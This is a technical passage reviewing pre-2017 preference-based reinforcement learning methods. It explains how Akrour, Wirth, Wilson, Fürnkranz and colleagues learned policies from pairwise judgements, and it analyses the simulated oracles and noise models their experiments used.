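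The overlap between bumps restores the information about neighbouring states that the clusters lost. If the judge prefers a run that passes through one state, the utility of nearby states goes up as well. Overlapping bumps also can't vary independently, which explains how 41 answers could be of any use with 700 features.

The researcher no longer has to name the features but still has to decide what counts as similar. Wirth and colleagues tuned the width and number of bumps once for each task. The number needed can also grow very quickly with the number of state variables. Ten centres along each axis make 100 bumps for two variables, 10,000 for four and 100 million for eight. Wirth and colleagues avoided covering the whole space by placing centres only on states from earlier runs, but this gives the model almost no information about regions that no run has reached.

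The computation time depended on how they fitted the weights. The version with bounded weights is a linear program, which a standard solver finished in less than 0.1 seconds. They also tried a Bayesian version, which estimates how uncertain the weights are by drawing 200,000 samples and discarding half. This took 80 to 90 seconds in the grid world and 100 to 150 seconds in the other tasks, and it had to be repeated after every new answer. The extra computation didn't consistently improve the results. The linear program did better in the grid world and about as well as the best Bayesian variant in the bicycle task, while one of the Bayesian variants converged fastest in the swing-up task. They ran only the linear program on the acrobot because they lacked time.

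Gritsenko and Berenson had used another method to learn a non-linear utility in 2014. According to the survey, they turned the preferences into a ranking and trained decision trees to predict a run's place in it. Ranks are a somewhat arbitrary scale, because the step from fifth to fourth place counts as much as the step from second to first. The trees also used features designed for the task.

Kupcsik and colleagues came closest to avoiding features of the run. In their handover experiment, they modelled the utility with a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs have similar utilities and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The inputs were the policy parameters, which controlled the arm's path and stiffness, and a description of the task. After training on people's feedback, the model could predict the utility of new parameters without moving the robot. According to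 Wirth and colleagues, performance improved steadily and levelled off after 80 policy updates.

This seems to conflict with the failure in 2011, when Akrour and colleagues also fitted a utility directly to policy parameters. The choice of parameters probably explains the difference. Making an arm slightly stiffer changes the handover slightly, and a Gaussian process assumes this kind of regularity. The 121 weights of a neural network lack it. In the handover experiment, the design work went into choosing a few parameters with predictable effects.

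Gaussian processes are also slow to fit. The model compares every pair of data points, and the standard calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points, so doubling the data makes it take eight times as long. Policies with more parameters need more data because they can differ in more ways. Wirth and colleagues therefore judged the method most likely unsuitable for policies with many parameters, which would need large numbers of both runs and preferences.

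## Why the policies stayed small

A utility function can rank runs, but the algorithm still has to find a policy whose runs rank highly. Many methods did this by trying one set of policy parameters after another, which took more runs when the policy had more parameters.

### Trial and error with parameters

*Direct policy search* treats a policy as a list of numbers. The algorithm changes the numbers, runs the policy, scores the run and repeats, keeping the changes that raise the score. In the 2011 maze experiment, Akrour and colleagues used a simple version, the (1+λ) evolution strategy with λ = 7:

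1. Make seven copies of the best policy so far, adding random noise to the 121 weights of its neural network.
2. Run each copy for 2,000 time steps and score it with the utility function plus the exploration bonus.
3. If the best copy beats the current policy, put it in that policy's place and multiply the variance of the noise by 1.5. If not, divide the variance by the fourth root of 1.5, so that four failures cancel one success.
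4. After ten rounds, show the winner to the expert.

That makes 70 runs per query. The simulated expert saw 39 policies on average before the robot reached its target, so the robot needed roughly 2,700 runs, or more than five million time steps. When the expert judged every candidate directly, the robot needed 140 judgements and 140 runs. The utility function therefore cut the expert's work by almost three quarters but multiplied the robot's runs by about 19. If each run took a minute, the robot would need about 45 hours instead of about two.

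The trade-off was better in another simulated experiment, where two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena while staying close together. The utility function reduced the number of expert judgements by about 90%. There were 35 runs between queries, so the total number of runs rose only to about three and a half times what it had been.

According to Wirth and colleagues, direct policy search is inefficient because it ignores the order of events within a run. A failed mountain car run contains 1,000 actions, but the search gets one score for all of them. If the car builds up momentum well for 100 steps and then brakes at the wrong moment, the low score counts equally against the good steps and the bad one.

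Value-based methods, the main alternative, estimate how good each state is from the relation

V(s) = r(s) + γ·V(s′)

where s′ is the state that follows s under the current policy. Every step of a run supplies one such equation. These methods can also combine runs. Suppose one car climbs the left slope quickly and then wastes its momentum, while another reaches the same state slowly but goes straight from there to the flag. A value-based method can join the two good halves, whereas direct policy search can only pick the better run.

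Value-based methods need the Markov property, meaning that the current state and action determine the chances of what happens next. The maze robot's sensor readings lacked this property because many places looked the same to it. Direct policy search doesn't need the Markov property and works with any policy a robot can execute.

The number of runs needed also depends on the number of parameters, d. Changing one parameter at a time takes d + 1 runs just to find which way to move. Changing them all at random avoids this, but the number of runs still grows roughly in proportion to d, even on a smooth problem. As a rule of thumb, Wirth and colleagues say that direct policy search suits policies with a moderate number of parameters, typically fewer than one hundred.

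### Similar weights, different behaviour

The relation between a policy's parameters and its behaviour is often far from smooth. For example, a mountain car policy might have a single parameter w, and accelerate right when w·v is positive and left when it is negative, where v is the car's velocity. With w = 0.01, the car always accelerates in the direction it is moving and eventually reaches the flag. Lowering w by 0.02, to −0.01, makes the car brake at every step and stay near the bottom. Yet raising w from 0.01 to 1,000 does not change the car's behaviour at all.

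A judge reacts to the policy's behaviour and never sees the network weights, w. This is why Akrour and colleagues learned so little in 2011 when they fitted a utility function to the weights. In *APRIL*, they noted that policy gradient methods, which adjust the weights in the direction that seems to raise the return, have the same difficulty because their guarantees assume a smooth relation between weights and behaviour.

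The solution was to search over the policy's parameters but learn the utility over its behaviour, described by clusters of sensor and motor readings. To score a set of parameters, the algorithm ran the policy, computed the features of the run and applied the utility function.

Akrour and colleagues' method could not work backwards from a desirable behaviour to the weights that would produce it, because that would mean inverting the dynamics of the robot and its surroundings. They had adapted their query rule from recommendation systems, which don't have this problem because the same features describe the products on offer and the customer's preferences.

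The algorithm used separate spaces for the policy and the utility because a policy needs enough parameters to express competent behaviour, but a few dozen answers are too few to learn a utility over that many numbers. As a result, the algorithm had to run every candidate policy before it could score it. In the cancer task, where the outcome was random, it simulated 11 treatments for each candidate. Scoring a run also meant fitting the utility function twice, once as if the judge would prefer the new run to the best one yet and once as if she wouldn't.

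### Policies with 37, 397 and 210 parameters

Some policies far exceeded the limit of one hundred parameters. In *APRIL*, both tasks used a network with two inputs, one hidden layer and one output. The mountain car network had 9 hidden neurons with three weights each, plus 10 weights for the output, or 37 in total. The cancer network had 99 hidden neurons and 397 weights.

Akrour and colleagues compared *APRIL* with inverse reinforcement learning and with CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimiser. On both tasks, *APRIL* matched inverse reinforcement learning after 15 iterations. Inverse reinforcement learning reached that level sooner, but it started from an expert's demonstration and could use a model of the task in every iteration, while *APRIL* received at most one bit of information per iteration. So on these tasks, about 15 comparisons could replace one expert demonstration.

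CMA-ES draws candidates from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones. On the mountain car task, it did not catch up within the iterations tested. On the cancer task, it stayed far from the target even without noise, and did worse with noise.

This was a hard test for CMA-ES, since it had no utility function and every candidate required a query. By default, it draws 4 + 3·ln(d) candidates per round for d parameters, rounded down, which is 14 for the mountain car's 37 parameters and 21 for the cancer policy's 397. So after 15 queries it had completed about one round on the mountain car and none on the cancer task. It must also estimate how the parameters vary together, which takes d(d + 1)/2 numbers, or 703 for the mountain car and 79,003 for the cancer policy. The comparison shows how much the utility function helped when queries were scarce,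 but not that CMA-ES was a poor way to search.

Akrour and colleagues used CMA-ES in 2014 to train a policy for the bicycle task. The policy was a network with four inputs, 29 hidden neurons and two outputs. They report 210 parameters, though the usual count would be 205. CMA-ES optimised a learned utility in a simulator, where it could test as many candidates as it needed. When the judge's answers had little noise, the policy could keep the bicycle upright after an average of 15 queries.

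Choosing one query could require nearly 100 complete policy searches. The algorithm drew one plausible set of utility weights and looked for the best policy under them. It then averaged all the plausible sets of weights under which this policy beat the best run so far, searched again with the average, and continued until the policy stopped improving. This took fewer than ten searches, but the algorithm repeated the procedure from ten random starts.

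Akrour and colleagues had first tried least-squares policy iteration, a value-based method, on the bicycle, but it didn't produce a decent controller from the learned utility. They blamed this on the method minimising the average squared error of its estimates, when the quality of the resulting policy depends on the largest error. Most bicycle controllers either fell within 300 steps or stayed up for all 30,000, which also shows how abruptly behaviour can change with the parameters.

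These results show that not every policy was tiny. But a parameter count is a poor measure of how hard a task is. The mountain car needs little more than a one-parameter rule, and the cancer policy maps two numbers to a dose. Many different settings of its 397 weights must give almost the same treatment, so the search only had to find one of them.

### A probability distribution over policies

Wilson and colleagues did without a utility function and learned about the policy parameters directly. They assumed that the judge has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer whichever run looks more like what that policy would do. The algorithm keeps a probability for every possible policy, which measures how likely it is to be the target, and goes through the following cycle:

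1. Draw pairs of policies according to their current probabilities.
2. Run both policies of each pair for a few steps from the same state.
3. Choose one pair of runs and ask the judge which is better.
4. Raise the probability of policies that behave like the preferred run, and lower that of policies that behave like the other.

At the end, the algorithm returns the most probable policy.

Step 4 needs a distance d between two runs. If the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂, the probability of this answer under a candidate policy π is

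Pr(τ₁ ≻ τ₂ | π) = Φ((E[d(τ₂, τ_π)] − E[d(τ₁, τ_π)]) / (√2·σ))

Here τ_π is a run of π from the same starting state, E is the average over such runs, σ allows for errors by the judge, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. (Wirth and colleagues print the two distances the other way round in their survey, which would contradict their own explanation.) Bayes' theorem then gives the new probability of each policy:

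Pr(π | answers) ∝ Pr(π) × the product of these probabilities over all the answers

Suppose there are only three candidate policies, A, B and C, all equally likely at first, and σ = 1. A typically ends up at distance 1 from the preferred run and 3 from the other, B at distance 2 from both, and C at distance 3 from the preferred run and 1 from the other. Under the formula, the judge's answer has a probability of 0.92 if A is the right policy, 0.5 if B is and 0.08 if C is. After this one answer, A has a probability of 0.61, B 0.33 and C 0.05.

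With continuous parameters, the algorithm can't list all the policies, so Wilson and colleagues sampled them by *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. In its simplest form, this is a random walk through the parameters. At each step, the algorithm proposes a slightly changed policy and divides the new policy's probability by the current one's. If the ratio is above 1, it moves to the new policy. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio. Over a long walk, the time it spends in each region is proportional to the region's probability.

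Wilson and colleagues proposed two rules for choosing a query. The first accepts a pair of policies if their runs are expected to differ by more than a threshold, because the judge's answer can then rule one of them out. The second picks the query that is expected to change the probabilities most. In tests on four benchmark problems, they found that choosing queries actively could be substantially more efficient than choosing them at random.

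Extra dimensions make this method harder to use in two ways. The first comes from the ordinary Euclidean distance that Wilson and colleagues used, which counts every state variable, whether or not the judge cares about it. Suppose the judge cares about only one variable, and a candidate policy matches the preferred run exactly on that variable but differs from the other run by 3. With σ = 1, the formula gives the judge's answer a probability of 0.98. Adding 100 irrelevant variables that vary independently from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 raises the two distances to about 14.1 and 14.5, and the probability drops to 0.59. Chance differences in the irrelevant variables also change each distance by about 1, which is about three times the gap produced by the relevant variable.

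The other problem is the random walk. It has to take smaller steps when the policy has more parameters, so the number of steps grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. Each step also requires simulated runs of the proposed policy from the starting state of every query so far. As an invented example, 20 queries with ten runs each and a walk of 10,000 steps would require two million short runs.

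Akrour and colleagues reported using 15 queries on the bicycle task, compared with about 20 for Wilson and colleagues. They attributed the improvement to learning a utility over trajectories instead of learning the policy parameters, which they said reduced the number of parameters by a factor of five. They noted that a neural network would have made the policy of Wilson and colleagues more compact but much less smooth to optimise. The query counts are weak evidence for this explanation because Akrour and colleagues showed the judge whole rides, while Wilson and colleagues showed only short runs.

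### Racing policies against each other

Busa-Fekete and colleagues avoided needing a distance by comparing whole policies. Wirth and colleagues describe the method as estimating the probability that policy π₁ is better than π₂ from the share of comparisons that runs of π₁ win against runs of π₂. If the judge finds two runs equal or can't compare them, each gets half a win, so the method can handle incomparable outcomes such as the two treatments in the cancer task.

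CMA-ES supplies the candidates, and a race decides between them. The race uses Hoeffding's inequality, according to which the true winning rate after N comparisons lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

of the observed rate with a probability of at least 1 − δ. As soon as this margin is small enough to show that a candidate is inferior, the algorithm drops it and spends no more queries on it.

With δ = 0.05, establishing that a policy is better than its opponent takes 12 comparisons if it wins 90% of the time and 185 if it wins 60%. The race therefore saves many queries when some candidates are clearly worse, but few when the candidates are about equally good, as they often are late in learning.

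CMA-ES then draws new candidates, which require new comparisons. A preference between π₁ and π₂ contains no information about a new policy π₃, because the method has no utility function to score π₃'s runs and no distance to relate them to earlier ones. Wirth and colleagues conclude that the method needs many preferences. Even a small policy may need several rounds of candidates.

### Reusing old runs without a model

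In 2016, Wirth and colleagues found a way to reuse earlier runs. When a mountain car at rest at position −0.5 accelerates left, it moves to about −0.501, regardless of the judge's preferences or the policy the car was following. The algorithm can therefore store every observed transition (a state, an action and the next state) and use it again whenever its estimate of the utility changes.

Each iteration went as follows:

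1. Update the utility function with the latest answer and use it to recompute the utility of every stored state.
2. For the next state in each stored transition, draw the action that the current policy would now take.
3. Estimate Q(s, a), the total utility to be expected after taking action a in state s. The algorithm, least-squares temporal difference learning, finds the Q-function that best fits all the transitions together.
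4. Make actions with a high Q more likely, without changing the policy too much.
5. Collect ten new runs and ask the judge to compare the one with the highest estimated utility with the best run yet.

Step 4 uses *relative entropy policy search*, which limits how far the new policy can depart from the old one. The solution has the form

new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / η)

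where V(s) is a baseline for the state, and a tighter limit leads to a larger η. Take two actions that are equally likely at first, one of which is better than the baseline by 1 and the other worse by 1. If η is 1, the probability of the better action rises to 88%, but if η is 10 it rises only to 55%. The second policy continues to try both actions, which gives the judge different runs to compare. Wirth and colleagues concluded that controlled random exploration of this kind was sufficient, and that the elaborate query rules of earlier methods might be unnecessary.

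The formula gives probabilities only for the states and actions in the data. To extend them to other states, the algorithm fits a Gaussian process, giving more weight to the examples with higher values. It doesn't search over policy parameters, so the rule of thumb about one hundred parameters doesn't apply. But the method still needed radial basis functions as features, and fitting the Gaussian process took most of the computing time.

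The savings in experience were large. The bicycle task took at most 12,500 transitions (25 iterations of ten runs, each with up to 50 steps), and the swing-up took up to 24,000. However, Wirth and colleagues tuned several settings by hand on the same preference tasks, including the limit on policy changes, and their query counts leave out any answers used for that tuning.

### Models, simulators and real robots

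The table below, based on the survey by Wirth and colleagues, shows what each pre-2017 method required. Where a method had several requirements, the table gives the one hardest to meet outside a simulator.

| Requirement | Methods |
|---|---|
| A known model of the dynamics | Zucker and colleagues; Gritsenko and Berenson; Jain and colleagues; Runarsson and Lucas; Sugiyama and colleagues; Wirth and Fürnkranz (chess) |
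| A simulator that can start in any state | Fürnkranz and colleagues; Wilson and colleagues |
| Transitions collected in advance, or a suitable set of policy parameters | Akrour and colleagues, 2014 |
| A suitable set of policy parameters | Akrour and colleagues, 2011; Akrour and colleagues, 2012; Busa-Fekete and colleagues; Kupcsik and colleagues |
| Discrete states and actions | Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2013 |
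| None of these | Wirth and colleagues, 2016 |

Eight of the 15 entries needed a known model or a simulator that could start from any state. This was not a great obstacle in chess and Othello, where the model is the rules of the game, or for a robot arm moving through a known room, where the model is mostly geometry. But a planner can exploit small errors in a model, so its plan may not work on the real robot. Accurate models are much harder to get for tasks that involve balance, contact, or a patient's response to a drug.

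Starting a run from any chosen state is just as hard outside a simulator. To repeat one of Wilson and colleagues' bicycle queries on a real bicycle, someone would have to set it leaning at a given angle, with the handlebars turning at a given speed, and then do exactly the same for the second run.

The methods that only needed policy parameters could in principle run on a real robot from the start. Akrour and colleagues designed their 2011 method to work without a simulator because they considered simulators impractical for swarms. They still tested it in one for reproducibility, and 2,700 runs would have been a lot for a physical robot. Wirth and colleagues observe that researchers often assumed a simulator for direct policy search because it needed so many runs.

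Another option was to collect transitions beforehand, so that the algorithm could compute new policies from the stored data without any further movement. In 2014, Akrour and colleagues used 1,000 random transitions for the Nao robot, the equivalent of 100 of its ten-action runs. The cart-pole took 33,000, which would be 55 minutes of movement at a tenth of a second per action. Wirth and colleagues call this approach unrealistic in many settings. Random actions will seldom keep a bicycle upright, for example, so they reveal little about how to ride one.

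Kupcsik and colleagues could train a policy on a real robot arm because their model could score new parameters without running them on the arm, but this worked only for a policy with few parameters. The Nao robot's policy was also small, with one action to choose for each of its 13 or 20 states.

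## How a simulated oracle answers a query

Most of the early experiments replaced the human judge with a *simulated oracle*, a program that answers queries from a reward or other score hidden from the learner. A typical experiment went like this:

1. The experimenter chose a task with a known reward and hid the reward from the learner.
2. The learner produced two runs and submitted them as a query.
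3. The oracle computed a score for each run, usually the sum of its rewards.
4. It returned the run with the higher score. In some experiments it occasionally returned the other one, to imitate a judge who makes mistakes.
5. The experimenter graded the learned policy, usually by the same hidden score.

Suppose one mountain car run reaches the flag in 110 steps and another in 125. With a reward of −1 per step, the returns are −110 and −125, so the oracle picks the first run. The learner receives only this choice, not the 15-point difference in returns or the rule that fewer steps are better.

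### Each paper's rule

The oracles differed more than this outline suggests, and some of them did not use the task's reward at all.

| Paper | Task | What the oracle picks | Added errors | How the experimenters graded the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Mountain car | the run that reaches the top sooner, or else gets closer to it | none | steps to the top |
| | Cancer | the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity after 12 months | none | the same sum |
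| Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2012 | Cart-pole, mountain car | the action with a significantly higher average return | none | share of learned policies that were good enough |
| | Cancer | the action that wins significantly more paired treatments | none | tumour size, toxicity and death rate |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | All four tasks | the run closer to what a hidden policy would do | Gaussian | expected return |
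| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Grid world | the run with the higher hidden utility | ridge | the same utility |
| | Cart-pole | the longer run | ridge | share of the run spent in balance |
| | Bicycle | presumably the run with less lean (average squared angle) | ridge | the same average |
| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Grid world, bicycle, swing-up | the higher sum of rewards | none | reward |
| | Acrobot | the run that finishes in fewer steps | none | steps |

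Akrour and colleagues' 2012 rule for mountain car ranks failed runs by how close the car came to the top at any point, whereas the usual reward gives them all the same return. The extra information helps most at the start of learning, when failures are common. With this rule, the experimenters also gave the judge the kind of hint about progress that a designer would otherwise have to put into the reward.

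Fürnkranz and colleagues compared actions on the cart-pole and the mountain car by simulating up to 200 runs per action from the same state. They recorded a preference only if a t-test found a significant difference between the average returns. With three actions available, this produced a preference for about 63% of the possible pairs on the cart-pole and 35% on the mountain car. They kept the numerical reward in these two tasks to compare their method with an older one that required it. Wilson and colleagues objected that the first version of Fürnkranz and colleagues' method had no explicit interaction with an expert and relied on knowing the reward.

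The cancer task had no reward to average, so Fürnkranz and colleagues counted each dose's wins across ten pairs of treatments. They compared the treatments in each pair by the partial order described earlier, with toxicity measured at its peak and the tumour at the end of treatment. They then used a sign test at the 10% level to decide whether one dose had won significantly more often. If all ten pairs are comparable, a one-sided test requires eight wins, because a given dose would win at least eight pairs only 5.5% of the time if the two doses were equally good, but at least seven 17% of the time. If only three pairs are comparable, winning all three is not enough.

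This partial order also made it harder to grade the learned policy. On 200 new simulated patients, none of the four constant doses was better than another on both toxicity and tumour size, and the learned policy didn't beat all of them on both either. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed that no random mixture of the constant doses was better than the learned policy on both measures. They then compared death rates, and the learned policy's was the lowest.

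### An oracle with a policy in mind

For each task, Wilson and colleagues designed a near-optimal target policy by hand, and their oracle tended to pick the run closer to what this policy would do. The distance between two runs was the sum of the distances between their states and between their actions at every step. They used the reward only to grade the learned policy.

An oracle of this kind can reject a good run because it solves the task differently from the target policy. Suppose the target policy for the mountain car starts by driving left for ten steps. In run A, the car drives right for ten steps, which starts a swing from the other side. In run B, it alternates between left and right and hardly moves. If left is −1 and right is +1, run A differs from the target by 2 at every step, or 20 in total, while run B differs by 2 at every other step, or 10 in total. The differences in position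 and speed add less than 1 to either total. The oracle therefore picks run B, even though run A may be the start of a good solution. An oracle that added up the usual rewards would rate the runs equally, because both are penalized for ten steps.

### Five ways to model errors

A *noise model* gives the probability of each answer. Let z be the score of the first run minus the score of the second, and P the probability that the oracle picks the first. These are the main options:

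- With no noise, P = 1 whenever z is positive.
- With a constant error rate ε, P = 1 − ε whenever z is positive, no matter how small or large the gap is.
- The logistic model is P = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T)). A higher temperature T means more errors.
- The Gaussian or *probit* model is P = Φ(z / (√2·σ)), with Φ again the cumulative normal distribution. It describes a judge who estimates each score with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of √2·σ.
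- The *ridge* model is P = (δ + z) / 2δ for gaps smaller than δ. This is a straight line from 0 at z = −δ to 1 at z = δ. Larger gaps never produce an error.

For the two mountain car runs of 110 and 125 steps, with T = 10, σ = 10, δ = 20 and ε = 0.1, the logistic model gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) = 0.82 that the oracle picks the shorter run. The probit model gives Φ(1.06) = 0.86, and the ridge model gives 35/40 = 0.875. The table also covers a gap of one step and a gap of 150 steps, such as 110 against 260.

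| Noise model | Gap of 1 | Gap of 15 | Gap of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant error, ε = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Logistic, T = 10 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.9999997 |
| Probit, σ = 10 | 0.53 | 0.86 | practically 1 |
| Ridge, δ = 20 | 0.525 | 0.875 | exactly 1 |

The logistic, probit and ridge oracles behave almost identically when two runs are close, because all three are nearly guessing. They also differ little in practice when the gap is 150, where the logistic oracle makes one error in about 3.3 million answers and the ridge oracle makes none. Only the constant-error oracle still gets one answer in ten wrong at that gap. It is also the only noisy oracle that is reliable when the runs differ by a single step, which is unlikely of a person watching two cars.

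T, σ and δ are in the same units as the score, so their values can only be interpreted relative to its scale. If an experimenter multiplies all the rewards by ten but keeps T fixed, a gap of 15 between two runs becomes 150 and the oracle makes almost no errors. A reported temperature of 10 is therefore uninformative without the typical score gap between runs.

In the first table, only the experiments by Wilson and colleagues in 2012 and by Akrour and colleagues in 2014 added errors. Wilson and colleagues write the probit formula without the √2 because they add a single error to the difference instead of one to each run. The two versions differ only in what σ means, so the same value of σ gives different probabilities. With σ = 10 and a gap of 15, their version gives 0.93 instead of 0.86. None of these oracles used the constant-error or logistic model, though the logistic formula appears on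 the learner's side in the 2016 method.

### The ridge model in practice

Akrour and colleagues had already used the ridge model in the poster *Interactive Robot Education*. They worried that with a fixed δ, one unusually large mistake could prevent the learner from finding a utility function that fitted all the other answers. They therefore assumed that δ could differ from one answer to the next and was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum M. Averaging the ridge formula over these values gives

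P = ½ + (z / 2M)·(1 + ln(M / |z|))

for gaps smaller than M. With M = 20 and a gap of 15, P is 0.98. This is higher than the 0.875 for a fixed δ of 20, because δ is below 15 in three quarters of cases and the answer is then always right.

In the poster's grid world, for example, the hidden reward is 1 in the goal cell, in one corner, and halves with every step away, down to 1/256 in the opposite corner. This also explains why some cells are hard to tell apart by comparison. The learner assumes that the 25 weights form a vector of length 1, so dividing the rewards by 1.33 puts them on the same scale. A run that spends nearly all its time in the centre of the grid, where the robot starts, then has a utility of about 0.05, compared with about 0.19 for a run that spends it two steps from the goal.

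Akrour and colleagues used M = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for the oracle. At M = 0.25, the oracle picks the better of these two runs 94% of the time, but at M = 1 it does so only 71% of the time. The largest possible gap on this grid is about 0.75, so at M = 1 the oracle can make a mistake on every pair of runs.

One reason for choosing this model over the Gaussian and logistic ones was that M is easy to interpret. M is the difference in utility above which the judge makes no mistakes, so an experimenter can set it by estimating how different two runs must be before nobody could confuse them. The robot also had limited computing power, so the model needed a formula that could be averaged exactly over δ.

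### The case for oracles

In 2012, Akrour and colleagues gave reproducibility as their reason for simulating the judge. Another researcher can program the same rule and get the same answers, which isn't possible with a person's judgments on a given day. Simulation also makes it easier to repeat an experiment many times, and more runs make the averages more precise. The average of 101 runs has a standard error of about a tenth of the spread between individual runs, compared with nearly half for five runs. Akrour and colleagues had only five runs when they judged a real robot themselves in 2013, so one bad run could visibly shift their average.

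An oracle also lets the experimenter control the judge. Akrour and colleagues' grid-world experiment tested six combinations of the oracle's actual noise and the noise the learner assumed, with 21 runs of each. Their curves extend to 60 queries per run, so this one small task required about 7,500 answers. People could hardly have supplied that many, and they could not have made mistakes at three prescribed rates.

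The experimenter can use the hidden score to count the judge's errors as well as to grade the policy, because the experimenter knows the right answer. A learner cannot count these errors. As Akrour and colleagues pointed out in 2014, their program could not distinguish a judge with inconsistent preferences from one whose preferences do not serve her goal.

It also makes sense to start with an oracle, because a method that cannot learn from a tireless, consistent judge is unlikely to learn from a person. A failure with an oracle is therefore more informative than a success, particularly if the oracle was built on the learner's own assumptions.

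### Hidden rewards that fit the learner's features

If the experimenter builds the oracle from the same features as the learner's linear utility, the right answer is guaranteed to be among those the learner can find. The overlap in features varied between papers and between tasks in the same paper.

The learner could represent the oracle's preferences exactly in the 2012 test with random vectors, because Akrour and colleagues drew the hidden weights from the space the learner searched. It could also do so in the 2014 grid world, where the oracle had one hidden number per cell and the learner had one weight per cell. On the cart-pole, the oracle picked the longer run, while the learner had nine bell-shaped features over the pole's angle and speed. These features can't express every preference about run length, but Akrour and colleagues found that the one closest to the upright position got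 the largest weight. That feature therefore captured most of the oracle's preference, which must have helped the learner succeed after two queries.

The two control tasks in the 2012 paper are an exception. Their features measured the share of time a run spent in each cluster of sensor readings, but not the length of the run or the order of events. The oracle judged mountain car runs by how soon they reached the top, and cancer treatments by the patient's condition after the last month. No set of weights could reproduce either rule exactly, but the method still matched inverse reinforcement learning after 15 comparisons. This is better evidence for the method than a success in the grid world would have been.

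In 2016, Wirth and colleagues also gave their learner one weight per cell in the grid world, and described the linear utility as exact. But their oracle added up the rewards without discounting, while their learner discounted each step by a factor of 0.98. If one run gets a single reward of 2 after 50 steps and another gets a single reward of 1 at the start, the oracle picks the first. A learner with the right reward for every cell would give the first run a utility of 0.73 and the second a utility of 1, so the oracle's answer would push it away from the correct weights. In their other tasks, the learner used radial basis functions, which could only approximate the reward.

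Fürnkranz and colleagues avoided the problem because their method has no utility function, though nothing guaranteed that its classifiers could represent the best policy.

Wilson and colleagues' learner had no utility function either, but it shared more with its oracle than the other learners did with theirs. It assumed the judge had a target policy in mind and measured distance in a particular way, and both were true of the oracle. Wilson and colleagues write of the "expert policy parameters" the learner should find, which suggests that the target policy also belonged to the same family as the learner's candidates. A person may have no target policy in mind, and even if she does, she is unlikely to compare runs by adding up differences in position, speed and throttle.

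### Errors drawn from the learner's own formula

A Bayesian learner uses its noise model to determine how much weight to give each answer. If the oracle generates its errors from the same formula, those weights are optimal. If the errors follow a different pattern, the learner will give some answers too much weight and others too little.

This problem does not arise for the oracles in *APRIL* or the 2016 paper, because they made no deliberate errors. The 2016 learner still allowed for errors. Its formula for the probability of an answer under a given set of weights combined a strict rule, which gave zero probability to any answer that contradicted those weights, with a small logistic term whose share shrank as answers accumulated. After 20 answers, a contradictory answer could have a probability of at most 2.5%. Wirth and colleagues left the analysis with noisy preferences to future work.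 In the experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues, an error could arise only when random variation in the simulated runs passed the significance test.

The concern does apply to Wilson and colleagues. Their oracle compared runs as the learner's model described, then answered at random "based on its evaluations". The paper gives only one noise level, σ = 1, apparently for both the oracle and the learner. Under one selection rule, the learner also used this noise level to choose queries, looking for two candidate policies whose runs differed by more than 1.64, the value at which Φ reaches 95%. If one of the two policies was the target, and always produced the same run from the same start, the oracle would pick the right run at least 95% of the time. With a human judge, the learner would have to guess σ and might ask about pairs the judge can't tell apart.

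Wilson and colleagues concluded that their inference procedure works, and this set-up can support that conclusion. The procedure recovered the target policy in all four tasks, even from randomly chosen queries. This was worth testing because the procedure relies on several approximations and could have failed even if every assumption about the judge was correct. However, the experiments could not test whether those assumptions were correct.

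Akrour and colleagues let the learner's assumptions about the oracle differ from the oracle's actual behavior, but only within the ridge model. The M that the learner assumed was equal to the oracle's in three of the six combinations and larger in the other three, so the learner never overestimated the oracle's reliability.

The missing case, in which the learner assumes a smaller M than the judge's, is the dangerous one. Suppose the learner assumes M = 0.25, the judge's real M is 1, and the judge compares two runs whose utilities differ by 0.3. The judge picks the worse run with a probability of about 17%, but the learner's formula gives that mistake a probability of zero. After such a mistake, the learner therefore assigns zero probability to the true utility function. Later answers cannot raise it, because Bayes' theorem multiplies probabilities. The learner would end up with a wrong utility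 function that happened to fit the mistake. A logistic or Gaussian model would avoid this problem because neither gives any answer a probability of exactly zero.

### Tasks that did not need preferences

A simulated oracle works only where the experimenter can state in advance which of any two runs is better, so most tasks in these experiments did not need preferences. The mountain car, the cart-pole and the grid world all have simple rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning can use directly.

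A task with a known reward can still be a reasonable test. Hiding the reward from the learner shows how many comparisons it needs to make up for not having it, and this count is useful for comparing algorithms. The count may not apply to a task without a known reward if people's preferences there are more complex than the hidden rule, which can usually be stated in one sentence.

In their version of the cancer task, Fürnkranz and colleagues left some pairs of treatments unranked to avoid deciding how much toxicity a smaller tumour was worth. The oracle in the 2012 paper by Akrour and colleagues added tumour size to toxicity, giving the two equal weight. This was sensible inside the simulator, where the risk of death depends on the same sum. For a real patient, a doctor would have to judge how to weigh them. The simulated oracle omits that judgment because its formula fixes the weights before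 the first query.

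## Errors and inconsistencies that the oracles left out

The Gaussian and ridge models describe a judge who has one fixed standard and sometimes misreads how well a run meets it. People can also make random mistakes, change their minds or care about something the learner can't observe. Sometimes no single reward can reproduce their preferences, even when they make no mistakes. The table lists eight ways a judge's answers can depart from a fixed reward, and how work from 2011 to 2016 dealt with each.

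| Departure | Example | Simulated oracles | Learning methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | She presses the wrong button, although one car reached the flag and the other did not | none | slack terms or a small error probability in some methods |
| Error on a close pair | She misjudges two cars that took 110 and 111 steps | Wilson and colleagues; Akrour and colleagues, 2013 and 2014 | the same formulas |
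| Indifference | Both cars idle at the bottom | Fürnkranz and colleagues; the acrobot oracle of 2016 | no preference recorded, or half a win each |
| Incomparable runs | One treatment is less toxic, the other leaves a smaller tumour | Fürnkranz and colleagues, cancer task | no preference recorded, or half a win each |
| Circular preferences | She prefers B to A, C to B and A to C | none | only methods without a utility function could store them |
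| Changing standards | At first she rewards any movement, later only reaching the flag | none | the error level could vary, but not the utility |
| Attention to the end | She forgets a rough ride that finished smoothly | none | none |
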